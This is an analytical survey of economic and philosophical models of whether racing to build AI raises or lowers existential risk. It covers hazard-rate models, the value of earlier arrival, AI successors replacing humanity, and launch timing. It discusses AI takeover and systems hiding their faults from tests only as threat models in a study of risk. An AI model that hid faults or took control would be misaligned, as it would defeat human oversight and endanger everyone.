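H = ∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA

where A is the level of technology and δ(A) is the hazard rate at that level. Each level contributes its hazard rate multiplied by the time spent there, so moving faster through any of them lowers the total.

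Faster progress can lower total risk while raising the risk in a particular year, so people living through an acceleration may think it has made them less safe overall. Suppose the hazard rate is 0.2 percent a year for 20 years and 1 percent a year for the next 20, after which the danger ends. If progress is twice as fast, each period lasts 10 years. The hazard rate in year 15 is then 1 percent instead of 0.2 percent, but the chance of a catastrophe over the whole period falls from 21 to 11 percent.

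To lower total risk, faster progress also has to bring forward the end of the danger. If rivalry brings a dangerous level of AI forward from 2036 to 2034, but the safer level that follows still arrives in 2046, the dangerous period lasts twelve years instead of ten. If both arrive two years earlier, the dangerous period still lasts ten years, and the world spends two fewer years facing whatever dangers existed before it.

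Faster progress may improve the chance of survival only slightly. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main example, the hazard rate is now about 0.1 percent a year, and a ten-year leap forward raises the chance of long-run survival from about 65 to 65.7 percent. By the same formula, a two-year leap adds only about 0.13 percentage points. In the invented case of the three AI companies, speeding up by two years added two percentage points of risk, about fifteen times the gain from a two-year leap.

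The model also implies that permanent stagnation ends in catastrophe, since any constant hazard rate eventually adds up to near-certain disaster. This is a weak argument against a temporary pause, because five years at 0.1 percent a year add only about half a percentage point of risk. A contributor to *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth* objects that stagnation might be better if risk is low now and the peak ahead is very high. For example, if crossing the peak carries a cumulative hazard of 0.5, staying at a hazard rate of 0.01 percent a year is safer for the first 5,000 years, so crossing is better only for someone who cares about what happens after that.

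If the yearly risk of catastrophe never falls far enough, catastrophe is eventually certain however fast technology advances, but the pace of progress still affects how soon it comes. Humanity could expect to last 1,000 years at a constant risk of 0.1 percent a year, but only 100 years at 1 percent.

### When the steps themselves are dangerous

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider transition risk. They assume the hazard rate, or danger per year, is proportional to the pace of progress raised to a power, ζ. If ζ is 1, doubling the pace doubles the hazard rate but halves the number of years needed for the same steps, so the total risk is unchanged. If ζ is 2, doubling the pace quadruples the hazard rate, so the total risk doubles. This could happen if developers start each new experiment before they have learned from the last one.

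The table combines both kinds of risk. At the baseline pace, state risk contributes 0.5 to the cumulative hazard and transition risk 0.2, with ζ equal to 2.

| Pace | Years | State risk | Transition risk | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the baseline | 200 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 33% |
| Baseline | 100 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 50% |
| 1.58 times the baseline | 63 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 53% |
| Twice the baseline | 50 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 52% |
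| Four times the baseline | 25 | 0.13 | 0.80 | 40% |

The safest pace here is 1.58 times the baseline. Up to that pace, faster progress makes people both richer and safer. In the newer version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the risk-minimising growth rate is "typically positive and may easily be high".

The safest rate of progress can be positive but still slower than today's. If state risk contributed only 0.05 in the example, the safest pace would be half the baseline. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business leaders, wrongly treats Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper as a general case against slowing down, although it quotes a passage in which they explain that faster growth can increase transition risk and that the safest rate may be finite.

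### Safety as something richer societies buy

The simplest model gives no reason to expect that advanced technology will ever be safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find one in wealth. They imagine a planner who can give up some consumption to reduce the danger. If A is the most that people could consume and x is the fraction they keep, the hazard rate is

δ = δ̄ A^α x^β

where δ̄ sets the overall scale, α measures how much more dangerous technology becomes as it advances, and β measures how much the danger falls when people give up consumption.

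As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them. In the main example, once consumption has quadrupled, giving up 1 percent of it reduces well-being by half as much as before, and the future is more worth protecting. The planner therefore accepts all the risk at first and later gives up a growing share of consumption for safety. The hazard rate rises and then falls, a pattern called an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar one that economists have proposed for pollution. Long-run survival is possible in this model only if γ, a number that measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls, is greater than 1.

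Faster growth then also brings the richer, safer period sooner and makes the planner more careful today, because the future looks better.

In the example, the hazard rate peaks at about 0.18 percent a year around 25 years from now. It then falls slowly, eventually halving about every 170 years, so more than nine-tenths of the remaining danger comes after the peak. The 65 percent chance of survival therefore depends on centuries of good policy.

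The planner's response can also make speed safer when the danger comes from the steps themselves. Without a planner, a brief acceleration raises transition risk if ζ is above 1, but with one, ζ must be above 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 in the example, where β is 2 and γ is 1.5. This higher cutoff assumes that one safety measure can protect against many experiments at once, as monitoring wastewater for new diseases can. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that the assumption doesn't hold for safety equipment that every laboratory needs. The higher cutoff also applies only after the planner has begun spending on safety, about 25 years from now in the example. Until then the cutoff remains 1, so this result does little to support accelerating AI now.

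### Whether anyone would act like the planner

As Harris (2023) explains in *Summary*, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that a 2020 draft of the paper made consumption the source of danger, when the most worrying risks probably come from technology. He also doubted that real societies would behave optimally, and that more work on safety would be enough. Technology for deflecting asteroids, for example, might also have military uses that increase the danger.

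The 2024 version answers the first objection by making the hazard rate depend directly on technology. It avoids the second by assuming that β is greater than α, so a society can always reduce the danger by holding consumption constant and spending all further growth on safety. If a society can't do this, catastrophe is unavoidable in the model unless consumption falls to zero.

The third objection is the most important for competitive AI investment. Carl Shulman raised it in the discussion of leopold's *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019), the post that introduced the first draft. He argued that fear of falling behind competitors leads to dangerous technology no matter how rich societies become. A single planner wouldn't have that fear. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model of the race to AGI, giving every firm more resources makes AGI safer if there are few firms but more dangerous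 if there are many.

Current spending on reducing existential risk also looks far below what the planner would choose. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate by Shulman and Thornley that $400 billion of well-targeted spending over ten years would cut the risk of existential catastrophe in that decade from 1.85 percent to 1.75 percent or less. That would cut the risk by at least 5 percent for 0.06 percent of world consumption. If the estimate is even roughly right, governments are failing to make an investment that would be well worth the money.

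Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy can reduce or reverse the benefit of acceleration, but argue that a slowdown lowers total risk only if the policy failure is severe and lasting enough to outweigh the benefit of getting rich sooner. For AI, even a short failure may be enough, because later wealth could not undo irreversible harm that occurred while policy was poor. Growiec (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calls for stronger safeguards against such harm from transformative AI.

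### When safety takes time

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample to their own result, in which protection improves over time regardless of technology. Suppose the hazard rate is 0.1A/(1 + t)², where A is the level of technology and t is the number of years from now. If technology grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the chance of long-run survival is 82 percent. If it grows as (1 + t)^0.8, the chance falls to 61 percent, and if the exponent is 1 or more, catastrophe is certain. Faster progress is harmful here because it brings danger sooner but doesn't speed up protection.

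Arguments for delaying AI usually weigh the AI risk that waiting removes against the other risks people face in the meantime. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, guessed that a superintelligent AI built in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research would remove about one percentage point. But delay also leaves people exposed for longer to other dangers that a safe superintelligence could protect them from. On these figures, waiting reduces total risk as long as those dangers add less than about 1 percent a year. Natural disasters such as asteroid strikes add about 0.0001 percent, and even Trammell and Aschenbrenner's figure for all man-made dangers is only 0.1 percent. Since the benefit of a year's research is a guess, the comparison mainly shows how large that benefit must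 be for delay to reduce total risk.

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* assumes that the danger of deploying AGI falls exponentially while a constant background risk continues. If deployment ends the background risk, the best moment to deploy comes when the chance of disaster has fallen to

p = b/(b + k)

where b is the background hazard rate and k is the rate at which the danger of deployment falls. After that, waiting adds more background risk than it removes from deployment. The table shows the safest wait if deploying today would carry a 20 percent chance of disaster.

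| Background risk per year | Danger halves every 5 years | Danger halves every 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 24 years | 57 years |
| 1% | 8 years | No wait |
| 3% | 10 months | No wait |

Slower safety research can therefore justify either a longer wait or no wait, depending on the background risk. The calculation includes only the chance of survival, so it leaves out the people who would die of other causes during the wait.

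### What safety progress depends on

The two sides can agree on all the hazard rates and still disagree about whether faster progress lowers total risk. Suppose AI development takes ten years, with a state risk (one that accumulates over time) of 0.5 percent a year, and ends in a step that would have a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster without further safety progress. Over those ten years, safety progress halves that chance twice, to 5 percent. Now suppose rivalry cuts the ten years to five.

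| What produces safety | Danger of the final step | Total chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, ten years | 5% | 9.6% |
| Race, safety depends on calendar time | 10% | 12.2% |
| Race, safety depends on experience, with 50% more use per year | 7.1% | 9.4% |
| Race, safety depends on the level of technology | 5% | 7.3% |

Across the rows, the same acceleration raises the risk, leaves it almost unchanged or lowers it. Wealth could belong in either of two rows. It depends on the technology if AI itself produces the money for safety, and on calendar time if the money comes from growth in the rest of the economy. Gan's model of the race is closest to the row for calendar time, and without any safety learning, going as fast as possible is best in that model too.

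To see which row fits best, an assessor could compare models of similar capability built at different dates. If the later ones misbehave less, something other than capability has made them safer. That doesn't prove the extra time was responsible, because the later developers could also use stronger models in their research. Comparing models of different capabilities built at the same time would help show whether danger grows with capability. A contributor to *We can pause early (before AIs pose significant risk) at little cost* observes that nobody has found a scaling law in which misalignment predictably gets worse as capability improves. But such trends cover only the faults that current tests can detect, and a more capable system may be better at hiding its faults.

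The value of extra research time may also depend on which models are available. Gan cites Amodei's argument that safety researchers can achieve much more with current models than with earlier, weaker ones. Suppose research halves the danger every ten years with weak models and every five years with strong ones. Five years with each would reduce a 20 percent danger to 7.1 percent. Two years with weak models and eight with strong ones would reduce it to 5.7 percent, although the final system would arrive on the same date. An estimate of acceleration should therefore include which stages rivalry shortens, as well as the total time it saves.

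Useful evidence on deployment experience would include the share of serious faults that developers found through ordinary use and how quickly they fixed them. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 3* suggests a related extension of the original model, in which some safety technology is a side effect of other research. Experience is much less useful against a disaster that comes without smaller warnings, since nobody can learn from the disaster afterwards.

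The argument that growing wealth lowers risk needs evidence that safety spending rises faster than income. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020. They consider this far too low because it leaves out the cost of regulation and of measures that also prevent smaller disasters. A single year's figure also can't show a trend. For an AI race, the assessor would want to know whether companies spend a larger share of their revenue on safety as it grows, and whether they keep doing so when a rival catches up.

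### Speeding up one technology

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main result applies when every technology that affects the danger arrives sooner in the same proportion. They say it doesn't cover speeding up some technologies without the others. Competitive AI investment mostly has this uneven effect, and it may even slow other fields by taking their engineers, electricity and funding.

Faster AI progress also weakens the argument from wealth, because the world has less time to grow richer before AI becomes dangerous. If the rest of the economy grows by 3 percent a year and AI reaches a dangerous level two years early, the world is about 6 percent poorer when that happens than it would have been two years later. A planner would then want to spend less on safety at the same level of AI, unless AI had already added the missing wealth.

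**Differential technological development** is the alternative to changing the overall pace. It means slowing dangerous technologies or speeding up protective ones, so that protection arrives earlier relative to the danger. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that several years of it could be quite valuable if transformative AI might come soon. Suppose a dangerous AI capability arrives in year 10, a defence against it arrives in year 14, and the hazard rate between the two dates is 3 percent a year.

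| Change | Danger arrives | Defence arrives | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Year 10 | Year 14 | 11.3% |
| All technology 25% faster | Year 8 | Year 11.2 | 9.2% |
| Only the dangerous capability faster | Year 8 | Year 14 | 16.5% |
| Only the defence faster | Year 10 | Year 12 | 5.8% |

AI accelerates by the same amount in the second and third rows, but risk falls in the second and rises in the third. Anyone who cites Trammell and Aschenbrenner in support of an AI race is treating the third row as if it were the second.

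Racing can increase exposure to the new danger even if AI also speeds up work on the defence. Suppose AI doubles the pace of that work as soon as the dangerous capability arrives. In the race, the remaining six years of work then take three, and the defence arrives in year 11. In the baseline, the remaining four years take two, and the defence arrives in year 12. The race therefore leaves people exposed to the new danger for three years instead of two. If the defence also ended other dangers, getting it a year sooner would make up for the extra exposure only if those dangers had a combined hazard rate of more than 3 percent a year.

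## Valuing earlier arrival when the long-run future counts

The estimates so far are in either years of acceleration or percentage points of risk, so comparing them requires a common measure. The choice of measure matters most to someone who gives people living a thousand years from now the same weight as people alive today.

### The future as the area under a curve

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord represents humanity's future as a curve whose height is the value humanity achieves per year. The total value of the future is the area under the curve, which equals the average yearly value, v̄, multiplied by the number of years humanity lasts, τ. Value could mean happiness minus suffering, or it could include things like knowledge and art, as long as people can assign it to particular times and add it up. The method therefore doesn't suit someone who cares about, for example,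 the average well-being of everyone who ever lives.

Ord does not discount later value. Economists discount money partly because people can invest it and because richer people gain less from each extra dollar, but these reasons don't apply to well-being itself. The chance that humanity dies out early is a better reason to give later value less weight. Ord would account for this risk by comparing futures of different lengths, an approach that also works when present choices change the risk.

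There are four simple ways to change the curve. In the table, which uses invented numbers, the present value v₀ is 1 a year, the final value vₑ is 3, the average is 2, and humanity lasts a million years.

| Change | Effect on the curve | Added value | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancement | Every level arrives d years sooner | (vₑ − v₀)d | One year sooner: 2 |
| Speed-up | Progress is permanently faster by a factor γ | (vₑ − v̄)(1 − 1/γ)τ | 1% faster: 9,900 |
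| Gain | Every year is better by a fixed amount a | aτ | 0.001 better: 1,000 |
| Enhancement | Every year is better by a fixed proportion b | b × v̄τ | 0.1% better: 2,000 |

The first two formulas assume that humanity's end date stays the same. An advancement brings every kind of progress forward by a fixed number of years. In a speed-up, the number of years gained keeps growing. When people talk about "speeding up" AI by two years, they are describing an advancement.

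### What a year sooner is worth

Suppose all progress jumps ahead by one year. Humanity skips the coming year at its present level, losing about v₀, and everything after that happens a year earlier than it would have. If the end date is fixed, humanity also gains an extra year at the end, worth about vₑ. Each year of advancement is therefore worth vₑ − v₀, or +2 in the example.

If the end also comes a year sooner, nothing replaces the skipped year, so the advancement is worth −v₀, or −1. In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving, where the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer.

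The end date is fixed if humanity lasts until the sun burns out or an asteroid strikes, but it moves if humanity ends through its own actions, such as fighting a nuclear war or exhausting its resources. If the probability of a fixed date is q, the expected value of the year in the example is 3q − 1, which is positive only if q is above one-third. Historical evidence that progress has improved people's lives doesn't help to estimate q, because it can't show whether progress also brings the end closer.

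With AI, it is hard to rule out that earlier arrival would also bring forward the end of humanity. If an AI system were certain to destroy humanity on arrival, a race that moved its arrival from 2036 to 2034 would simply take away two years of life at the present level.

The acceleration may also be temporary. If value levels off at 3 once AI has done all it can, the slower path eventually catches up, and the end date no longer matters. Each year gained is then worth the plateau value minus today's value, which is again 2.

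None of these results depends on how long humanity lasts. A common mistake is to treat earlier arrival as though it made every later year better by a fixed amount. An estimate probably contains this mistake if doubling the assumed length of the future also doubles the estimated value of arriving two years sooner.

### Why a small change in risk outweighs it

A future of a million years with an average value of 2 per year is worth 2 million. Cutting the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points is therefore worth 2,000, a thousand times as much as arriving a year sooner when the end date is fixed.

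In the invented case of the three AI companies, the loss from added risk is far larger than the gain from earlier arrival on both baselines. The race brings the technology two years sooner, which is worth at most 4, and adds three percentage points of risk, a loss of 60,000. On the baseline that removes only one company, the technology arrives three months sooner, which is worth 0.5, and the risk rises by 0.25 percentage points, a loss of 5,000.

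An increase in risk of 0.0002 percentage points would cancel the gain from arriving two years earlier. Nobody can measure so small a change, so on this view the assessment depends almost entirely on whether rivalry raises or lowers risk. If acceleration lowers total risk, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner think it often does, the reduction would be worth far more than the earlier arrival.

Arriving sooner is worth more if the final value is far above the average. If value grew with the cube of time as humanity spread through space, the final value would be about four times the average. With an average of 2, a year sooner would then be worth 7 instead of 2, still very little compared with 2,000. If value grew exponentially until the end, an advancement would make every later year better by the same proportion, and its worth would rise with the total value of the future. Ord doubts that physical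 limits would allow exponential growth for so long.

Ord thinks that efforts to advance progress could compete in value with reducing existential risk only if they advance some kinds of progress, such as defensive technology or the values that guide humanity, more than others.

### When a rival would have done it anyway

In the table, a speed-up is worth thousands of times as much as an advancement. If a company produces a speed-up that someone else would have produced later, it has only brought the speed-up forward, and Ord counts this as an advancement. To claim the larger value, a company would therefore have to argue that its technology will make science permanently faster and that no one else would have done the same later. Farming permanently sped up human progress, but people invented it independently in at least five parts of the world, so its first inventors probably only brought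 the speed-up forward. Historians disagree more about whether the industrial revolution would have happened elsewhere if it had not begun in Britain.

Suppose a company finds a method that makes all progress 1 percent faster, and its rival would have found the same method six months later. During those six months, the company's method puts the world 0.005 years ahead, or slightly less than two days. The lead then stops growing, because the rival would have had the method too. The company's contribution is worth 0.01, whereas comparing a world with the method to a world that never gets it would give 9,900, which is about a million times too high.

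The same test applies to improvements in safety. A safer design that rivals would have adopted two years later makes no permanent difference by itself, unless it prevents an irreversible disaster, such as extinction, in those two years. Ord thinks lasting improvements are most plausible where a choice becomes locked in, as might happen with the values that guide a powerful AI system.

### Why Bostrom puts safety before speed

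Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* estimates how many potential lives are lost to delay if humanity eventually settles space. The Virgo Supercluster, a large group of galaxies that includes ours, contains about 10^13 stars. If an average star could support 10 billion people, 10^23 people could live there at once. With lives of about a century, more than 10^13 potential lives would be lost for each second of delay. If people could live as computer simulations powered by the stars, the loss would be about 10^29 lives a second.

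Despite these numbers, safety is more urgent than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays that people can cause or prevent last for years or decades. If settled space remained usable for a billion years, a one-year delay would lose only about a billionth of its total value. One percentage point of extinction risk would lose as much expected value as a delay of 10 million years. In Ord's terms, a better future raises the value of both speed and safety, but a longer one raises only the value of safety.

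Bostrom's conclusion requires that additional happy lives keep adding value and that later lives count for nearly as much as earlier ones. It doesn't require a precise estimate of how many people could live in space, because that number appears on both sides of the comparison. Bostrom makes an exception for people who care only about those already alive, since many of them would die during a delay.

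Bostrom used the title phrase, "astronomical waste", for the value lost by settling space later, but many later writers use it for the value lost by never settling space, according to the EA Forum's entry *Astronomical Waste*.

### Whether AI successors would carry on

Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, accepts Bostrom's reasoning for asteroids but not for AI. An asteroid could leave a lifeless planet, whereas AI systems that destroyed humanity would presumably survive, build their own civilisation and perhaps settle space. Barnett calls this a replacement catastrophe, which would be terrible for the eight billion people alive but would not necessarily leave the future without value.

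Several replies to the essay dispute that AI would carry on in this way. Toby Tremlett pointed out that people might use AI to make a biological weapon before AI could survive without humans. If everyone died, the power stations would fail and the AI would stop too. Dylan Richardson doubted that AI systems would have minds like ours, and suggested that they might suffer or have only brief experiences tied to particular tasks.

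Even a thriving AI civilisation might produce much less value than a human one. A commenter in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* expects almost all future value to come from deliberate efforts to do good, and very little from the side effects of economic activity. If so, an AI civilisation's goals matter more than its productivity. An article from Forethought argues that AI systems that reflect carefully on moral questions might make better decisions than humans. Both arguments imply that the kind of AI that takes over could matter a great deal, and competition may affect which kind developers build.

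The argument about successors therefore changes what an assessor should measure. William MacAskill's *Existential risk, and an alternative framework* separates the length of civilisation's future from its average value. If another civilisation would use the same resources about as well, preventing human extinction adds less to total value, and improving the average matters relatively more.

In the example with a million-year future, suppose AI successors would achieve 90 percent as much value as humans. Cutting the risk of replacement by 0.1 percentage points is then worth 200 instead of 2,000. This is still a hundred times the value of the technology arriving a year sooner.

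### Whether delay would have lasting effects

Barnett also objects that nobody can predict effects over billions of years. Experts disagree about what a housing policy will do in twenty or thirty years, and few people would accept a devastating war because someone had calculated that it would bring benefits in the distant future. Barnett therefore gives most weight to the medical and economic benefits that AI could bring people alive today.

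Charlie Guthmann replied that broad outcomes can be easier to predict than details. An observer five million years ago could not have foreseen human history, but might have guessed that a species as intelligent as humans would come to dominate chimpanzees. Guthmann also objected that Barnett treats the harms as unpredictable and the benefits as reliable, even though new medicines take many years to develop and approve. Extinction is easier to predict than most long-run effects, because an extinct species will stay extinct almost regardless of what happens later.

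Vasco Grilo, who broadly agrees with Barnett, suggested that predictability depends more on how much the world changes than on how many years pass. If AI made the economy grow ten times as fast, people might be able to predict only years ahead instead of decades. This would weaken confident claims about both the benefits and the dangers of acceleration.

Barnett also argues that supporters of delay must show it would do more than postpone a world controlled by AI, which is the same test Ord applies to speed-ups. David Denkenberger replied that the stakes remain enormous unless human and AI futures are almost exactly equal in value. Barnett answered that this assumes humans who avoid a takeover now will keep control for billions of years, when they may lose it later anyway. Denkenberger also thinks humans will probably lose control eventually, but argued that even a very small chance of keeping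 it would leave a great deal at stake.

Suppose humans who avoid a takeover now have a 99 percent chance of losing control soon afterwards, by astronomical standards, and AI successors are 90 percent as good. Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points is then worth only about 2, the same as arriving a year sooner. Together, Barnett's two arguments can therefore cancel safety's advantage in a million-year future. In a billion-year future, the cut in risk would again be worth a thousand times as much as arriving a year sooner, so Denkenberger's reply depends on how long the future could be.

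### How fast present influence fades

Tarsney (2020), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, offers a way to model this disagreement. Suppose an action makes it slightly more likely that an intelligent civilisation will exist in a thousand years. The action stops affecting whether a civilisation exists after what Tarsney calls a nullifying event. A later catastrophe might destroy the civilisation anyway, or another civilisation might arise where the first had died out.

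If events that would nullify an action's effect have a constant hazard rate of r per year, the effect lasts 1/r years on average. An action that raises the chance of survival by p is then worth about pv/r, where v is the value of the civilisation per year. This gives later years less weight without treating later people as less important.

Barnett in effect argues that r is high for AI. The difference would disappear almost at once if AI successors were equally good, and after a delay if humans later lost control.

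In the version published in 2023, Tarsney compares spending $1 million on a health programme that adds 10,000 years of healthy life with spending it on work to prevent an existential catastrophe. Tarsney deliberately assumes that the prevention work raises the chance of survival by only 2 in 100 trillion. If Earth goes on supporting 6 billion years of healthy life each year, the expected benefit is 0.00012 years of healthy life for each year that the difference between survival and catastrophe lasts. That difference would have to last 83 million years on average for the prevention work to match the health programme.

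Elliott Thornley's summary of the paper puts the cutoff for r at about 0.0000012 percent a year if humanity stays on Earth. If humanity settles space, the cutoff rises to about 0.0135 percent, because value then grows roughly with the cube of time and later years count for much more. The difference then has to last only about 7,400 years. Less cautious assumptions also make the test easier to pass. If the money cut the risk by one in ten billion and a civilisation on Earth became a hundred times as valuable, the cutoff would be 0.6 percent.

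Policies on AI competition could change risk by far more than spending $1 million can. The table applies Tarsney's reasoning to the three percentage points of risk that the race adds in the invented case, with an average value of 2 a year. Tarsney does not apply the model to changes in timing, so the table's result is compared with Ord's formula, under which arriving two years sooner is worth at most 4.

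| Rate of nullifying events per year | Average duration of the difference | Cost of added risk, no successors | Cost of added risk, successors 90% as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 1 million years | 60,000 | 6,000 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 600 | 60 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 60 | 6 |
| 1% | 100 years | 6 | 0.6 |

Without successors, the added risk outweighs arriving two years earlier if the rate is below about 1.5 percent a year. With successors that are 90 percent as good, the cutoff is about 0.15 percent. Safety can therefore outweigh speed without any claim about billions of years, if the race adds three percentage points of risk. If it adds only 0.03 points, every loss in the table is a hundred times smaller, and speed outweighs safety in the last two rows.

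Since nobody knows r, an assessor may want to average over several values. Suppose there is a 99.9 percent chance that r is 1 percent a year and a 0.1 percent chance that it is 0.0001 percent. The difference then lasts about 1,100 years on average, and 1,000 of those years come from the unlikely case. Tarsney finds a much more extreme version of this pattern, in which averaging makes the case for focusing on the distant future overwhelming, but the case may depend on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits. Many philosophers doubt that such probabilities should decide what people do.

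In the race, an assessor who accepts the average would put the expected loss from the added risk at about 66 without successors and 6.6 with successors that are 90 percent as good. Both exceed the gain of 4 from arriving sooner. An assessor who ignores the one-in-a-thousand case would put the loss at 6 and 0.6, and would favour speed if there were such successors.

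## Weighing delay against danger for people now alive

The comparison changes if we count only the people alive today, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. Losing a million-year future then makes a catastrophe no worse, and the deaths that occur during a delay matter much more. Economists usually count income as well, and they infer the value of staying alive from what people will pay to avoid a small risk of death.

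### Where the 97 percent comes from

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, first compares launching a superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, with never launching one. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left to live. With it, Bostrom assumes that medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

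(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

or when x is below 1 − 40/1,400, which is 97.1 percent. The threshold depends on what medicine achieves. If a successful launch adds only 20 years of life, it falls to 33 percent.

Bostrom compares the launch to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. A patient who would accept a 50 percent risk of death from an operation as a last chance might still wait a year for a safer one. The 97 percent figure likewise compares launching with never launching, so it is a mistake to cite it as a reason not to slow down.

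### How long to wait

Suppose safety research reduces the danger of a launch by a fixed percentage each year. From Bostrom's timing model, it follows that the best moment to launch comes when the chance of disaster has fallen to

p = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate after it (1/1,400), and r is the continuous rate at which the danger falls, about 0.105 for a fall of 10 percent a year. The formula closely resembles the one from *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, with ordinary deaths in place of the background risk of extinction. The table shows the best wait for four levels of danger today.

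| Yearly fall in danger | Danger at which to launch | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% | Wait from 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

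This table has 31.4 years where Bostrom's has 14.3. A commenter in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* found the error in Bostrom's figure, and the formula gives 31.4.

An early launch is better when safety research is either very slow or very fast. If the danger starts at 50 percent and falls by 1 percent a year, waiting a year removes only half a percentage point of danger, while 2.5 percent of people die of other causes. If the danger falls by 90 percent a year, waiting greatly reduces it, but less than two years is enough. From the same starting danger, the longest wait is warranted when research moves at an intermediate speed, fast enough to be worth waiting for but slow enough to need many years to reduce the danger sufficiently.

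The next table follows three cases through Bostrom's further assumptions, each added to the ones above it.

| Assumption | 20% danger, falling 10% a year | 50% danger, falling 10% a year | 50% danger, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | None |
| Later years discounted at 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| Life is twice as good after the launch | None | 6.7 years | None |
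| Extra years matter less in a longer life | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

Discounting favours waiting because most of the 1,400 years lie far in the future, while people would lose the next few decades in a disaster. A better life after the launch favours hurrying, but only up to a point. Even if that life were infinitely good, someone who faced a 50 percent danger that was falling by 10 percent a year would wait 3.6 years to improve their chance of living to see it. The last row reflects ordinary caution, since few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately.

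The best launch date also differs from person to person. If the danger starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the formula gives a wait of about four months for someone with 10 years left to live and almost 13 years for someone with 60. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst-off favours an earlier launch, since the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

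### Arriving quickly and then pausing

Like Amodei, Bostrom expects safety research to achieve more with stronger models. He assumes that safety improves fastest just after developers achieve AGI, so he thinks a pause is most useful between then and full deployment.

In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away, and the danger falls by 5 percent a year until then. Once AGI exists, the danger falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for just under four months, then 25 percent a year for the next year, and slowly after that. The danger falls by almost half in the first 1.3 years with the finished system, a reduction that would take nearly 13 years at 5 percent a year.

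Suppose the danger starts at 20 percent. If AGI arrives on schedule, the best pause lasts about nine months, and developers launch after 5.8 years with a danger of 9.4 percent. If they could have AGI today, the best pause would last 1.3 years, and they would launch with a danger of 10.5 percent. The launch would come four and a half years sooner, with about one percentage point more danger. Bostrom's phrase for this advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", means reaching AGI quickly and then pausing before launch.

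The advice works only if someone can pause. If a race delivered AGI today and forced an immediate launch, the danger would remain at 20 percent. A leader just under four months ahead could use that time to reduce the danger to 14 percent. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and ends when a rival catches up, but he notes that the leaders are now only a few months apart. Competition may therefore shorten the years before AGI and also remove the pause, when extra time would reduce the danger most. Nobody has measured the rates in the scenario, so the size of this effect is unknown.

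Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. If it comes too early and seems pointless, people may refuse a later one that would have helped. An exemption for national security could move the work into military programmes, and a temporary ban could become permanent.

A fixed pause is also less useful than a plan that responds to evidence. Bostrom models repeated safety tests on a system whose danger could be anything from 1 to 99 percent. In one scenario, the tests lengthen the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and reduce the danger at launch by 2.2 percentage points. In another, they shorten the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raise the danger by 1.5 points. Both are improvements by Bostrom's measure because, with tests, safer systems can launch early while more dangerous ones are held back.

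### How much risk higher incomes can justify

Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, weighs the danger against economic growth. A planner chooses how long to use an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. In the simplest version, using it for another year raises everyone's later consumption by a proportion g and puts everyone's life at a risk of δ. The planner should stop when

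v = g/δ

where v is the value of a year of life divided by the value of a year's consumption. As in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, extra consumption matters less to richer people, so this ratio rises with income.

Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction. The planner should stop using AI when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. If a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption today, the stopping point depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises.

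| Value of an extra dollar when income doubles | Years of use | Final consumption | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by half | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| Falls by three-quarters | 4.5 | 1.6 times today's | 4.4% |
| Falls by seven-eighths | 2.4 | 1.3 times today's | 2.4% |

If the yearly risk were 2 percent, the planner would never start, whichever row is right.

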